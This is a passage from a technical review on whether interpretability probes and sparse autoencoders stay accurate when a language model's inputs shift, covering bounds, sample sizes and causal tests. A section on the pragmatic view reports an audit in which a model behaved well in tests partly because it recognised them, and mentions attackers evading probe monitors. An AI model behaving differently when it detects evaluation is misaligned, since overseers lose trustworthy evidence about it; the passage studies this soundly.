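In the experiment, both neural-network and linear probes lost accuracy, and larger models did not transfer better. The best average on left-out collections, 0.42, came from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The two models with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 and 0.36.

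### A probe that kept its advantage

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) avoided uncertain labels by using a task in which the prompt alone determines the right answer. Each prompt randomly pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds a block of distracting text, and ends with a question about which action word was paired with one of the nouns. Language models often name the wrong word. The researchers used a linear probe to try to recover the right one from the activations at the end of the prompt.

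The researchers treated disagreement between the probe and the model as a sign that the model was wrong, and gave it more weight when the probe was confident. They compared this error detector with the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest-scoring answers. The table shows how much higher the AUROC of the frozen probe's detector was, averaged from the published results for each of six models.

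| Test condition | Average lead over the model's confidence | Models with a positive lead |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.120 | 6 of 6 |
| New nouns and action words | 0.110 | 6 of 6 |
| New distracting text | 0.104 | 6 of 6 |
| New amount of distraction | 0.086 | 6 of 6 |
| New words and new distracting text | 0.074 | 5 of 6 |
| New amount and new distracting text | 0.073 | 5 of 6 |

The exception with two simultaneous changes is OLMoE-1B-7B. It had the smallest lead under the training conditions, 0.018, and this lead turned into deficits of 0.08 and 0.15.

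This is the cleanest covariate shift among these studies. The prompt always determines the correct word, so any loss has to come from the layer or the readout, not from less informative inputs. The result for new action words is less clear than the others, because a probe trained to choose among one set of words cannot output a word outside it.

These figures do not show that the probe kept all its accuracy, because its lead over the baseline could stay the same if the probe and the model's confidence both became less accurate. The lead also depends on which baseline is used. Before any shift, across 16 models, the detector was only 0.025 ahead of one based on the entropy of the model's answer probabilities (95% confidence interval −0.025 to 0.078).

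This result still differs sharply from the one in ProbeDrift, where the probe fell behind the model's confidence at the mildest shift. The most likely reason is that the changes in the binding task are much narrower. The question, the format and what counts as a correct answer all stay the same, much as they do when a medical probe is applied to a new specialty.

### Do sparse autoencoders transfer better?

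A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to split a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any given input. Researchers hope that single features correspond to general concepts. If they do, a feature might transfer to new kinds of data better than a probe trained on one dataset. Like any readout, though, an SAE cannot restore information that the layer has lost.

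Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this on answerability, or whether a question can be answered. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 131,000 features, trained on the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2. They searched for the single features that best predicted answerability on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. They then applied these features and ordinary linear probes to four other datasets.

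On SQuAD, the best features were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%. On the other datasets, neither was consistently better. Some features matched the linear probes on questions similar to those in SQuAD. Both methods did well on equations in which a variable might lack a value, but only in the later of the two layers tested. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions, and the linear probes did badly on questions about celebrities, where a few features worked well.

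The best evidence about the cause comes from the earlier layer, where the features chosen on SQuAD transferred poorly. When Heindrich and colleagues searched that layer again with labels from the new datasets, they found good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities. The layer and even the SAE still held the information, but the search on SQuAD had picked the wrong features. This is another case of readout mismatch, except that the problem is the choice of feature instead of the probe's weights.

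Part of the failure may be due to the labels. In SQuAD, a question is answerable if the passage contains the answer. In the celebrity dataset, each question is about the age of a named person, such as Gerard Butler, and the text never gives it. The question is labeled answerable if the person is famous enough for the model to have learned about them. By SQuAD's rule, all of these questions would be unanswerable, so a readout that had learned that rule perfectly would fail here. Transfer worked best on the equations, which follow SQuAD's rule because the needed values are either in the text or missing from it. The change in labels cannot explain the whole failure, because the yes-or-no questions also depend on the passage.

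Combining several features gave higher accuracy than the best single feature on SQuAD, but not on the other datasets. Training on the yes-or-no questions instead of SQuAD generally made transfer worse. In the yes-or-no dataset, the unanswerable questions are paired with passages from other, similar examples. A feature or probe can therefore succeed by detecting that a question and a passage don't belong together, which doesn't help when the passage is about the right subject but leaves out the answer.

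## Can the size of the shift be estimated well enough to use a bound?

The size of the shift usually can't be estimated well enough to use a bound. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the shift, and samples of old and new inputs generally provide only a lower one. The main exceptions are when people know how the new data was produced. If it is possible to label a random sample of deployment inputs, a few hundred to a few thousand labels give a firmer answer than any of the bounds.

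| Bound | What it requires | What unlabelled inputs can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | An upper limit on δ | A lower limit on δ |
| Density ratio | An upper limit on the largest ratio, w | A lower limit on w |
| Chi-squared | An upper limit on the average squared ratio | An estimate that can miss rare inputs with very high ratios |
| Ben-David | The divergence term and λ | The divergence term, if the family of classifiers is simple |

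### Total variation distance

The natural way to measure δ is to train a classifier to tell inputs from P and inputs from Q apart. Let a be its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on P and its accuracy on Q. Then

δ ≥ 2a − 1

The probability that the classifier assigns an input to Q is 2a − 1 higher under Q than under P. Since δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, δ is at least 2a − 1, but a better classifier might find a larger difference. According to *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024), the estimate falls short of δ by exactly twice the gap between the classifier's error rate and the lowest possible one. If a classifier is right 52% of the time and the best possible one would be right 60% of the time, the estimate is 0.04 but the true distance is 0.20.

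*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) shows how easily a classifier can miss a small shift. Michel and Näf drew 10,000 points each from P and Q. Q was 99% P and 1% a separate cluster, so δ was just under 0.01. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability that each point came from Q. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it did no better than chance. With a cutoff of 0.7, it labeled 75 points from Q and only 13 from P as coming from Q, which gives an estimate of 0.006 for δ and strong evidence of a difference. Michel and Näf therefore developed a method that chooses the cutoff from the data and still gives a valid lower bound on δ.

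No comparable method exists for the upper limit. Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that on continuous data, any method whose upper limit is correct with 95% confidence for every pair of distributions must return 1, the largest possible distance, at least 95% of the time. This is true even if P and Q are identical, and however large the samples are.

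For example, suppose someone draws two lists of a trillion different prompts each from the same source, with no prompt on both lists. P is a random choice from the first list and Q a random choice from the second, so δ = 1. But 10,000 prompts from each list will almost certainly contain no repeats, so no analysis of the samples could distinguish them from 20,000 prompts from the original source, for which δ would be 0.

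Text is discrete, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but δ is still hard to estimate. Hore and Barber cite worst-case results for data with K possible values. An accurate estimate of δ takes far more than K/log K samples, and even telling identical distributions from clearly different ones takes on the order of K^(2/3). Ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form 10^30 different prompts, so even this simpler test would take around 10^20 samples.

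Hore and Barber propose a substitute, the blurred total variation distance, which adds random noise to the data from both distributions before comparing them. Its upper limit is the blurred distance between the two samples plus a margin, which is 0.017 at 95% confidence with 10,000 points from each distribution. In many dimensions, the points are so far apart that mild noise doesn't make them overlap, so the limit stays near 1 even for identical distributions. The limit can still be informative if the data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

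A linear probe's score is a single number, so its blurred distance is easy to limit, but the bounds require the distance between the old and new inputs, or between the old and new joint distributions of layer and label. In the review example, the frozen probe fails on the new reviews even though the blurred distance between the old and new activations is zero.

A lower limit on δ can rule out a bound. For example, the general bound for two labels is uninformative if a classifier exceeds 55.5% accuracy. Lower accuracy doesn't prove that the bound is usable, because a better classifier might exceed 55.5%.

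Knowing how the data arose can give an upper limit on the shift. Michel and Näf discuss mixtures in which a known share of the examples comes from a new distribution and the rest from the old one. The mixture's distance from the old distribution is then at most that share, whatever the new examples look like. Suppose a company opens its chatbot to a new country, and 150 of 10,000 randomly chosen requests come from there. With 95% confidence, the true share is below about 1.7%. If the other requests have the same distribution as before, δ is below 0.017, and H(Y|Z) for a two-valued property can rise by at most 0.12 bits. However, the samples cannot confirm that the other requests have the same distribution as before.

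### Density ratios

A sample cannot provide an upper limit on w either. Suppose 1% of deployment prompts contain code, but none of 10,000 prompts drawn from P do. The share of such prompts under P could then be anything from zero to about 0.03%, so w is at least about 33 and could be infinite.

Researchers can estimate the ratio as a function of the input if they make enough assumptions about it. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, study ratios that have no upper limit. Their method first compares Q with a mixture of P and Q. If the mixture is equal and the original ratio is r, the new ratio is 2r/(r+1), which never exceeds 2. The method estimates this bounded function, caps the estimate just below its maximum and converts it back into an ordinary ratio. The guarantees have several requirements:

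- Very high ratios must be rare enough that some power of the ratio above the second has a finite average over P. The formula for the error implies a stricter condition, because it shrinks with more data only if this holds for a power above the fourth.
- The bounded ratio must be a smooth function of the input, in a precise sense that depends on the estimator.
- Correcting a model for the shift takes many more unlabelled inputs than labelled ones. In the least smooth case that the theory covers, matching the accuracy possible with a known ratio can require the number of unlabelled inputs to grow as the square of the number of labelled ones. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would call for a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

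These guarantees limit the average squared error of the estimated ratio, not its largest error, so they do not provide the w that the density-ratio bound requires.

*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* makes different assumptions. Every deployment input must be possible under P, and high ratios must become exponentially rare. Two normal distributions with the same spread but different means already violate the second condition. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared error shrinks in proportion to

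n^(−2β/(d+2β))

where n is the number of inputs from each distribution, d the number of coordinates and β the smoothness of the ratio. With β = 1, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data in one dimension and a million times as much in ten. A language model's layer has thousands of coordinates.

If the ratio were known, one could estimate a frozen probe's loss on Q under covariate shift instead of only bounding the worst case. This would involve weighting each labelled example from P by its ratio, and would need no labels from Q. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that such weighting generally takes about e^D examples, where D is the KL divergence D(Q‖P) in nats. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies this result to rare events and treats e^D as the critical threshold for the sample size.

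For text, this threshold can be low or impossibly high. In the earlier example of texts of 1,000 independently chosen words, doubling one word's frequency from 1% to 2% gives a D of 3.9 nats and a threshold of about 50 examples, while doubling the frequencies of ten such words gives 44 nats and about 2 × 10^19 examples. *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) notes that if a neural network learns the ratio with a loss based on KL divergence, the data it needs also grow exponentially with that divergence.

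*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) offers the effective sample size as a check. It is low when a few examples carry most of the weight, and a low value means the weighted estimate is unreliable. A high value is less conclusive because the calculation leaves out inputs that never appeared in the sample, and those may have the highest ratios.

### Mutual information

Another approach is to estimate the layer's mutual information with the property on both P and Q, without estimating the size of the shift. This requires labels from Q, and the estimates have their own limits.

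In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove a limit on lower bounds that hold with 99% confidence for every distribution. Such a bound, computed from N samples, will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. With 10,000 samples, that is about 23 nats, or 34 bits. The reason is similar to the one in the example with two lists of prompts. A sample of N items with no repeats could come from an unlimited supply or from a list of only a few times N² items. The entropy of a random choice from such a list is only a little more than 2 ln N, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy.

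In one of McAllester and Stratos's simulations, the true value was 106 nats and each training step used 128 samples. One popular estimator gave 4.85 nats, which is ln 128, and another gave 35. Their own method, which estimates two entropies and subtracts one from the other, gave 104. But this estimate can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

This cap matters for the information between a layer and the whole input, or between questions and free-text answers, but not for the information about a two-valued property, because that cannot exceed 1 bit.

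A more common mistake with such properties is to subtract one lower bound from another. A probe's gain is a lower bound on the information in the layer, but the difference between two such gains does not bound the difference in information. Suppose the layer contains 0.9 bits on both P and Q. A probe trained on plenty of data from P gains 0.85 bits, and one trained on a little data from Q gains 0.5 bits. The 0.35-bit difference comes entirely from the probes.

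Bounding the fall in a layer's information from P to Q requires an upper bound on the information under P and a lower bound under Q. The label entropy H_P(Y) is always a valid upper bound. If two labels are equally common on P, that entropy is 1 bit, so if a probe gains 0.8 bits on Q, the information has fallen by at most 0.2 bits.

Two-sided limits on mutual information are possible when both variables have only a few known values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) derives them from a limit on the distance between the observed and the true joint distribution. Suppose a researcher sorts a probe's scores into ten bins and has 10,000 labelled examples of a two-valued property. With 95% confidence, the total variation distance is at most 0.029. The general bound from earlier, 2h(δ), turns this into an interval of 0.38 bits on either side of the estimate, which is wide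 for a quantity between 0 and 1 bit. The interval applies only to the binned score, not to the layer.

### A bound tested on 61 shifts

Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025) appear to have run the most extensive test of a bound on an information difference, in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*. They tested language models that answer questions about images. Their bound concerns the information shared between a model's input and its response, not the information in its inner layers, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes.

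They define effective mutual information as

I(input; model's response) − I(input; reference response)

The subtraction is meant to correct for differences between datasets. In a specialised field, for example, good answers may all use a narrow range of words, which lowers the mutual information even for a perfect model. Oh and colleagues then bound the fall in effective mutual information from P to Q. The simplified version of their theorem assumes that three relations stay the same: the probability of a reference response given the input, of an image given the question, and of a question given the image. It states that

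fall ≤ Ĥ (√JS(images) + √JS(questions)) + 8Δ^(1/4)

Here JS(images) is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and new images, and JS(questions) is the same divergence between the old and new questions. Ĥ is the largest value, over all inputs, of the entropy of the reference response plus the entropy of the model's response. Δ is an upper bound on how far the overall distribution of the model's responses diverges from that of the reference responses, summed over P and Q.

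Oh and colleagues tested four versions of LLaVA, an open model, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They created 34 synthetic shifts by blurring the images or covering them with artificial frost, and by adding typing errors to the questions or replacing words. For 27 natural shifts, they used other images at three levels of difficulty and translated the questions into six languages. They estimated both sides of the inequality from embeddings, which are vectors that other pretrained networks compute from texts and images.

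Across all four models, the correlation between the estimated fall and its estimated bound was 0.746 for the synthetic shifts and 0.565 for the natural ones. So the bound ranks shifts moderately well, and it accounts for 56% of the variation in the fall for synthetic shifts and 32% for natural ones. The result depends on the estimators, with the correlation ranging from 0.27 to 0.66 across 24 combinations of estimators and embeddings.

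A correlation cannot show that the bound is close to the actual fall, because the correlation would be the same if every bound were 100 times as large. The last term alone can make the bound very loose. With Δ = 0.01, that term is about 2.5, even if the inputs have not changed and the fall is therefore zero. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a Δ of about 0.00000002.

The experiments don't test the theorem's guarantee either, because they violate its assumptions. Pairing the same questions with blurred images changes the probability of an image given the question. Oh and colleagues also have a general version of the theorem with extra terms for such changes, but they tested the simplified one.

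The theorem is also false for some models and datasets. Suppose P consists of 2^20 equally common images, each with its own question, and the reference response is always "yes". The model gives a different response to every question and answers "yes" to only one. Q contains only that question and its image. The effective mutual information falls by 20 bits, from 20 on P to zero on Q. The input determines every response, so Ĥ is zero. Δ need not exceed 1, and the bound is then 8. The error is in a step of the proof that bounds the difference between two entropies without accounting for the number of possible responses.

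In this example, the model is wrong about almost everything on P and right about everything on Q, yet its effective mutual information is lower on Q. This measures how much the responses depend on the input, not whether they are correct. In the experiments, effective mutual information did track quality to some extent. Its rank correlation with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the reference ranged from 0.46 to 0.79, depending on the model and the type of shift.

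The formula may still help decide which of several new datasets to label first. Oh and colleagues left out Δ, the term that requires reference responses, and found that the two divergences between inputs still correlated moderately with the fall.

### How many labels would answer the question directly?

With a random sample of labelled deployment inputs, one can simply measure how well the frozen probe does. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. If the loss on each example lies in an interval of length B, then the chance that the average over n examples is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²/B²). For 95% confidence, this means that

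n = B² ln(40) / (2ε²)

labels are enough. For accuracy, B is 1, so a margin of 0.05 takes about 740 labels. For log loss with probabilities clipped between 0.01 and 0.99, B is 6.63, so a margin of 0.1 bits takes about 8,100. McAllester and Stratos use the same kind of interval for cross-entropy and contrast it with the cap on lower bounds for mutual information.

Hoeffding's inequality holds however much the losses vary within their range, so fewer labels are often enough. The table also gives rough figures from the normal approximation for a probe with 90% accuracy and for the clipped probe from the earlier mild-shift example, where 3% of the new inputs were exceptions. The last column gives the largest δ for which a total variation bound would limit the change from P to the same margin.

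| Measurement | Labels by Hoeffding's inequality | Labels by normal approximation | Largest δ for the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 0.05 | 740 | 140 | 0.05 |
| Clipped log loss within 0.1 bits | 8,100 | 490 | 0.015 |

At δ = 0.05, even the best classifier could tell old inputs from new ones only 52.5% of the time. The labelled sample works for a shift of any size, without assuming covariate shift or anything about the layer. Its labels also provide an estimate of H_Q(Y), which is needed to convert the loss into a gain in bits. With enough labels, researchers can refit the probe on some and test it on the rest to estimate how much of a drop comes from readout mismatch.

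The labels must be correct, and the sample must be random. The result applies only to the period the sample comes from, because users may behave differently later.

Error rates on rare events are harder to measure. To estimate to within 0.05 the share of requests for help with cyberattacks that a probe misses, developers need about 740 such requests. If one prompt in 1,000 is such a request, finding that many at random would mean labelling about 740,000 prompts. Developers can instead insert known examples into ordinary traffic, but the result then depends on how closely these resemble real requests.

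### When no labels are available

Sometimes a developer has to decide before deployment whether to rely on a probe. For some properties, such as whether a model believes its own answer, there may be no reliable labels outside artificial test cases. In these situations the developer may have only a bound to go on, and how useful it is depends on how well people understand the source of the shift.

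The best case is a shift that the developer caused. Suppose the probe's training data are deployment prompts that passed through a random filter, which kept half of all prompts and gave every prompt at least a 25% chance of being kept. The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is then 0.5 divided by the prompt's chance of being kept, so w is at most 2. If the frozen probe's information loss and readout mismatch add up to 0.081 bits on the filtered data, their sum cannot exceed 0.162 bits on all prompts. The developer can compute this bound without deployment labels or an estimate of the shift.

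If the cause of the shift is less clear, one can calculate how large the shift could be before the finding might no longer hold. For example, if the same probe is useful whenever the sum is below 0.3 bits, the density-ratio bound guarantees that it stays useful as long as no kind of prompt becomes more than 3.7 times as common. Someone who knows the product may be able to judge whether that limit is realistic. It might be for a chatbot whose users stay the same from month to month, but not for a probe trained on short sentences about cities and applied to real conversations, where almost every input is of a kind that never occurred in training.

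## How should one judge whether an interpretability finding transfers?

One can judge whether a finding transfers by stating exactly what should hold on the new inputs, then testing it on a random sample of them. For example, "this layer represents truth" can mean that the layer contains information about truth, that a particular probe decodes that information correctly, or that the model uses it. On new data, one of these can hold while another fails. Information measures can settle the first two claims, but showing that the model uses the information requires an experiment that changes the activations.

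### Presence, readout and use

It helps to give the three claims names:

- **Presence:** the layer contains information about the property.
- **Readout:** a particular probe or direction reads the property correctly.
- **Use:** the model's output depends on what the layer records about the property.

The identity for a frozen probe covers presence and readout:

gain = I_Q(X;Y) − I_Q(X;Y|Z) − readout mismatch

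Presence depends only on the first two terms, whose difference is the information in the layer, while readout also depends on the mismatch. A positive gain from a frozen probe on new data therefore also proves presence, since no probe can gain more than the layer contains. But a lack of gain doesn't refute presence, because the mismatch may offset the information in the layer.

A probe's success in recovering information from a network is weak evidence that the network learned it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated inputs that depend on two hidden numbers. Linear probes recovered both numbers almost perfectly from a network with random weights once it had about 100 units, matching their results on trained networks. But with 1,024 units, the two numbers explained 99% of the variation in the network's activations after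 training with a penalty on large weights, 78% after training without it, and about 20% with no training. Probes on trained networks also transferred better to new conditions, though probes on untrained networks did nearly as well when the networks were wide enough. Researchers who want to attribute a finding to training should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

A bound on the information in a layer can't show that the network uses that information. Suppose two networks are identical up to the chosen layer, but one passes the layer's truth unit on to the output and the other multiplies it by zero. The inputs, activations and labels have the same joint distribution in both networks, so every term of the identity and every bound on those terms are the same too. Measuring the model's output as well doesn't solve the problem. If two units always agree on the data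 and the later layers use only one of them, the data look the same whichever one they use. Changing one unit while holding the other fixed shows which one they use. Information measures can only rule out use, because if the layer contains no information about the property, neither does anything the network computes from that layer.

Amnesic probing, a common experiment, removes the information a probe has found and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the removal must be both complete and selective. If some of the information remains, the model may still be using it even if its behaviour stays the same. If the removal also damages unrelated information, that damage may cause the change in behaviour.

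*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies such tests to small models trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and the most recent bracket that was still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the models' performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket made performance collapse.

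Larger models also don't always make much use of information that can be read from their activations. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), researchers could read a concept's broader category from the activations of all four models they tested. Changing the activations along the same directions affected the word predictions of two Llama models fairly strongly, but often affected those of Qwen3 14B only weakly.

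### A procedure for new data

For presence and readout, the results of the earlier sections lead to a procedure with five steps.

1. **State the claim and the deployment inputs.** The claim should include a number, such as "the frozen probe gains at least 0.4 bits on next month's conversations". For open-ended chatbots, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that past conversations alone cannot identify the process that produces future ones, because users respond to the model's answers and to the interface. It is therefore safer to limit the claim to a particular product and period.
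2. **Check the covariate shift assumption.** Ask whether the same input could have a different label, or different label probabilities, in the new setting. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), which treats transfer as a separate tier of evaluation, points out that the people who curate new data may use other labelling standards. If the assumption fails, bounds that rely on it no longer apply. The identity still does, and so do measurements on labelled data.
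3. **Look for inputs that could not have occurred in training.** These may differ in language, length, format or system prompt. Any such inputs rule out a density-ratio bound, although the probe may still work on them, and their share is a lower limit on δ.
4. **Compute a bound if you can limit δ or w.** This usually requires knowing how the shift arose. If the bound guarantees the number in the claim, you don't need deployment labels.
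5. **Otherwise, label a random sample.** Compare the frozen probe, a refitted probe and an estimate of the ceiling, all on the same held-out examples.

The comparison has four typical outcomes:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Estimated ceiling | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Presence and readout both transfer |
| Low | High | High | The layer contains the property, but the old probe misreads it |
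| Low | Low | High | The layer has lost the information, or this type of probe is too simple to extract it |
| Low | Low | Low | The inputs reveal little about the property, or the ceiling estimate is too low |

If only the ceiling is high, a richer probe, such as a small neural network, is worth trying. If that probe does well, the layer contains the information, but a poor result leaves the question open because the probe may have had too few examples to learn from.

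### An invented example

In this invented case, a company runs a chatbot that helps people with programming. A linear probe on one of its layers estimates whether a user is a beginner, meaning someone with less than two years' experience. The company trained the probe on short questions from a forum, where the probe gained 0.53 bits. The developers now want to use it on long conversations with the chatbot. They decide in advance that 0.4 bits is the least that would be useful, and apply this threshold to both presence and readout.

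Although the definition of a beginner hasn't changed, a text doesn't fully determine whether its author is one. If beginners are more common among the chatbot's users than on the forum, the same question is more likely to come from a beginner when it is sent to the chatbot, and the covariate shift assumption fails. The forum data also contain no long conversations. The developers therefore can't use a bound. Instead, they ask a random sample of 5,000 users about their experience and take one conversation from each. For simplicity, suppose everyone answers truthfully and half are beginners, so the label entropy is 1 bit.

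The developers use 3,000 of the conversations to refit the probe and to train a language model that classifies users from the whole conversation. They use the language model's gain as their estimate of the ceiling. They test every classifier on the other 2,000 conversations. For simplicity, suppose each classifier has the same confidence in all its predictions. The frozen probe is always 90% confident, as it was on the forum, but now it is right only 78% of the time.

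| | Accuracy | Gain, in bits | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole conversation (estimated ceiling) | 93% | 0.62 | ±0.04 |
| Refitted probe | 89% | 0.50 | ±0.04 |
| Frozen probe with its confidence lowered to 78% | 78% | 0.24 | ±0.03 |
| Frozen probe | 78% | 0.15 | ±0.06 |

The information is still present in the layer when the inputs change. The refitted probe gains at least 0.46 bits after allowing for sampling error, and the layer contains at least as much information as the probe gains. The original readout does not transfer, because the frozen probe gains at most 0.21 bits.

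If the ceiling estimate is right, the identity implies that information loss and readout mismatch add up to 0.62 − 0.15 = 0.47 bits. The refitted probe's result limits the loss to at most 0.12 bits, so the mismatch is between 0.35 and 0.47 bits. Refitting recovers 0.35 bits, with 0.09 coming from correcting the old probe's overconfidence and 0.26 from changing which users the probe classifies as beginners.

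These margins use the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which is more cautious, gives a margin of 0.20 bits when probabilities are clipped between 0.01 and 0.99. Readout would still fail, but presence would be undecided, because the refitted probe's gain could be as low as 0.30 bits. About 8,100 test conversations would settle it. Whichever method the developers use, they must choose the layer and the type of probe without looking at the test conversations, because the best score from many combinations tried on the test data will be too high.

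The estimated ceiling may also be too low, because a better classifier might find more information in the conversations. If the conversations contain 0.75 bits about the label, the layer could be losing up to 0.25 bits instead of 0.12, and the refitted probe would be extracting 67% of the available information instead of 81%. If they determine the label completely, that share would fall to 50%. This affects any claim that the layer keeps most of the available information. It doesn't affect the verdicts on presence and readout, which don't use the ceiling, or the conclusion that the mismatch is at least 0.35 bits. A refitted probe that clearly outscored the language model would prove that the estimate was too low, since no probe can beat the true ceiling.

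The developers can now deploy the refitted probe, but they still don't know whether the chatbot adapts its explanations to the user's experience. To find out, they would have to change the activations along the probe's direction in these conversations and see whether the explanations change.

### Does a finding need causal grounding to transfer?

Some researchers consider tests of predictive accuracy too weak a basis for claims about new data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates three kinds of question. For a model that refuses harmful requests, they are:

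- **Association:** do certain activations occur together with refusal?
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- **Counterfactual:** for one particular prompt that the model answered, would different activations have made it refuse?

Evidence for one level doesn't support claims at a higher level. A probe can show that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. To see how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers. Between 47% and 54% of the claims, depending on how one counts conventional phrases, were worded so that readers could take them as stronger causal claims than the method supports. A typical example is reporting a probe's accuracy as proof that the model "encodes" something. Language models rated the claims, and the researchers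 had only 43 of them checked against the original papers. They stress that the result concerns wording and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

Their main argument about transfer is that two explanations can fit the training data equally well but make different predictions on deployment inputs. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the training data, a direction that seems to track sentiment may really track topic. The earlier example with the city unit and the "not" unit has the same structure. Researchers can predict some of these failures before deployment, without new labels, by checking whether the property varies in the training data independently of the things that usually accompany it.

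Causal theory also gives the use claim a precise meaning. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) hold that a network carries out a simple computation if its internal states can be translated into the steps of that computation so that intervening on the states has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding steps. In one of their examples, two hidden units are equal exactly when the first two inputs are equal. Together, the units can stand for the step "are these inputs the same?" if changing them affects the output just as changing the answer to that question would. For this example, they use a version of the theory in which interventions set units only to values that the units can take on actual inputs. A match verified on one set of inputs may therefore fail on a wider set.

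The opposing view is that a finding only needs to work when tested. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now judges its research by success on measurable tasks. Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and they were far from fully understanding what happened inside the model.

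The pragmatic argument is especially simple for a monitor, which has to classify the inputs it receives correctly, whether or not the model uses the information that the probe reads. Kramár and colleagues judged their probes for cyberattack requests this way, using test sets that all differed from the training data, and their results informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. They also built a system in which the probe passes uncertain cases to a language model. This system used the language model for less than 10% of prompts and missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. Joshi and colleagues single out this work as an example of claims that match their evidence, because Kramár and colleagues report how well the probes perform and make no claims about mechanisms.

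Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that a lie detector reacting only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking what would happen on a different distribution. It had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to transfer better, but tests mostly contradicted this.

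The pragmatic position is right when a monitor has a labelled random sample from deployment, because the sample measures the probe's performance on the inputs that matter, whatever the reason for that performance. The causal argument is stronger when there is no such sample, or when people change their inputs to defeat the monitor. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe. But it isn't clear that a causal analysis would do better in these cases. Joshi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their framework can predict failures.

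### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

Internal patterns can predict what a model will do on new inputs even if they don't cause that behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers that classified sequences of brackets. A sequence satisfies the counting rule if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the nesting rule if the brackets also close in a proper order. Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither, so the models could fit the training data with either one. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. On sequences such as "))((", which satisfy only the counting rule, some models followed the counting rule, others mostly followed the nesting rule, and a small group used only the first bracket.

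The researchers tried to predict which rule each model would follow on new sequences from its attention on familiar ones. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine how much each position draws on the others. In some models, a head distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest, which is information the nesting rule requires. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most of the new sequences. However, only 68% of the models that followed the rule this often had such a head.

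The presence of such a head had an AUROC of 0.85 as a predictor for models held out from the analysis. Training settings alone, such as the number of layers, did better, at 0.95. But a developer with a new kind of model needs a prediction for a combination of settings absent from the data used to fit the predictor. For such models, the settings scored 0.54, barely better than chance, while the attention heads still scored 0.73.

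To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues forced all attention to spread evenly over the sequence. Doing this to one type of head made models follow the nesting rule less often, as expected if the head helped implement it. Doing it to another type made them follow the rule more often, although both types predicted the rule about equally well. A researcher who relied only on the intervention might have discarded a useful predictor.

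The experiment also shows that whether a model depends on a component can change with the inputs. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). An intervention on familiar data therefore doesn't establish whether the model will depend on the component in deployment.

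A second experiment gave weaker results. It used 79 language models that turn statements into questions, a task in which the training data again fitted two rules. Of the models with the relevant attention pattern, 76% followed the rule that depends on sentence structure, compared with about 67% of all 79 models (inferred from the published figures). The pattern therefore improved the prediction only modestly, and removing it barely changed the models' behaviour.

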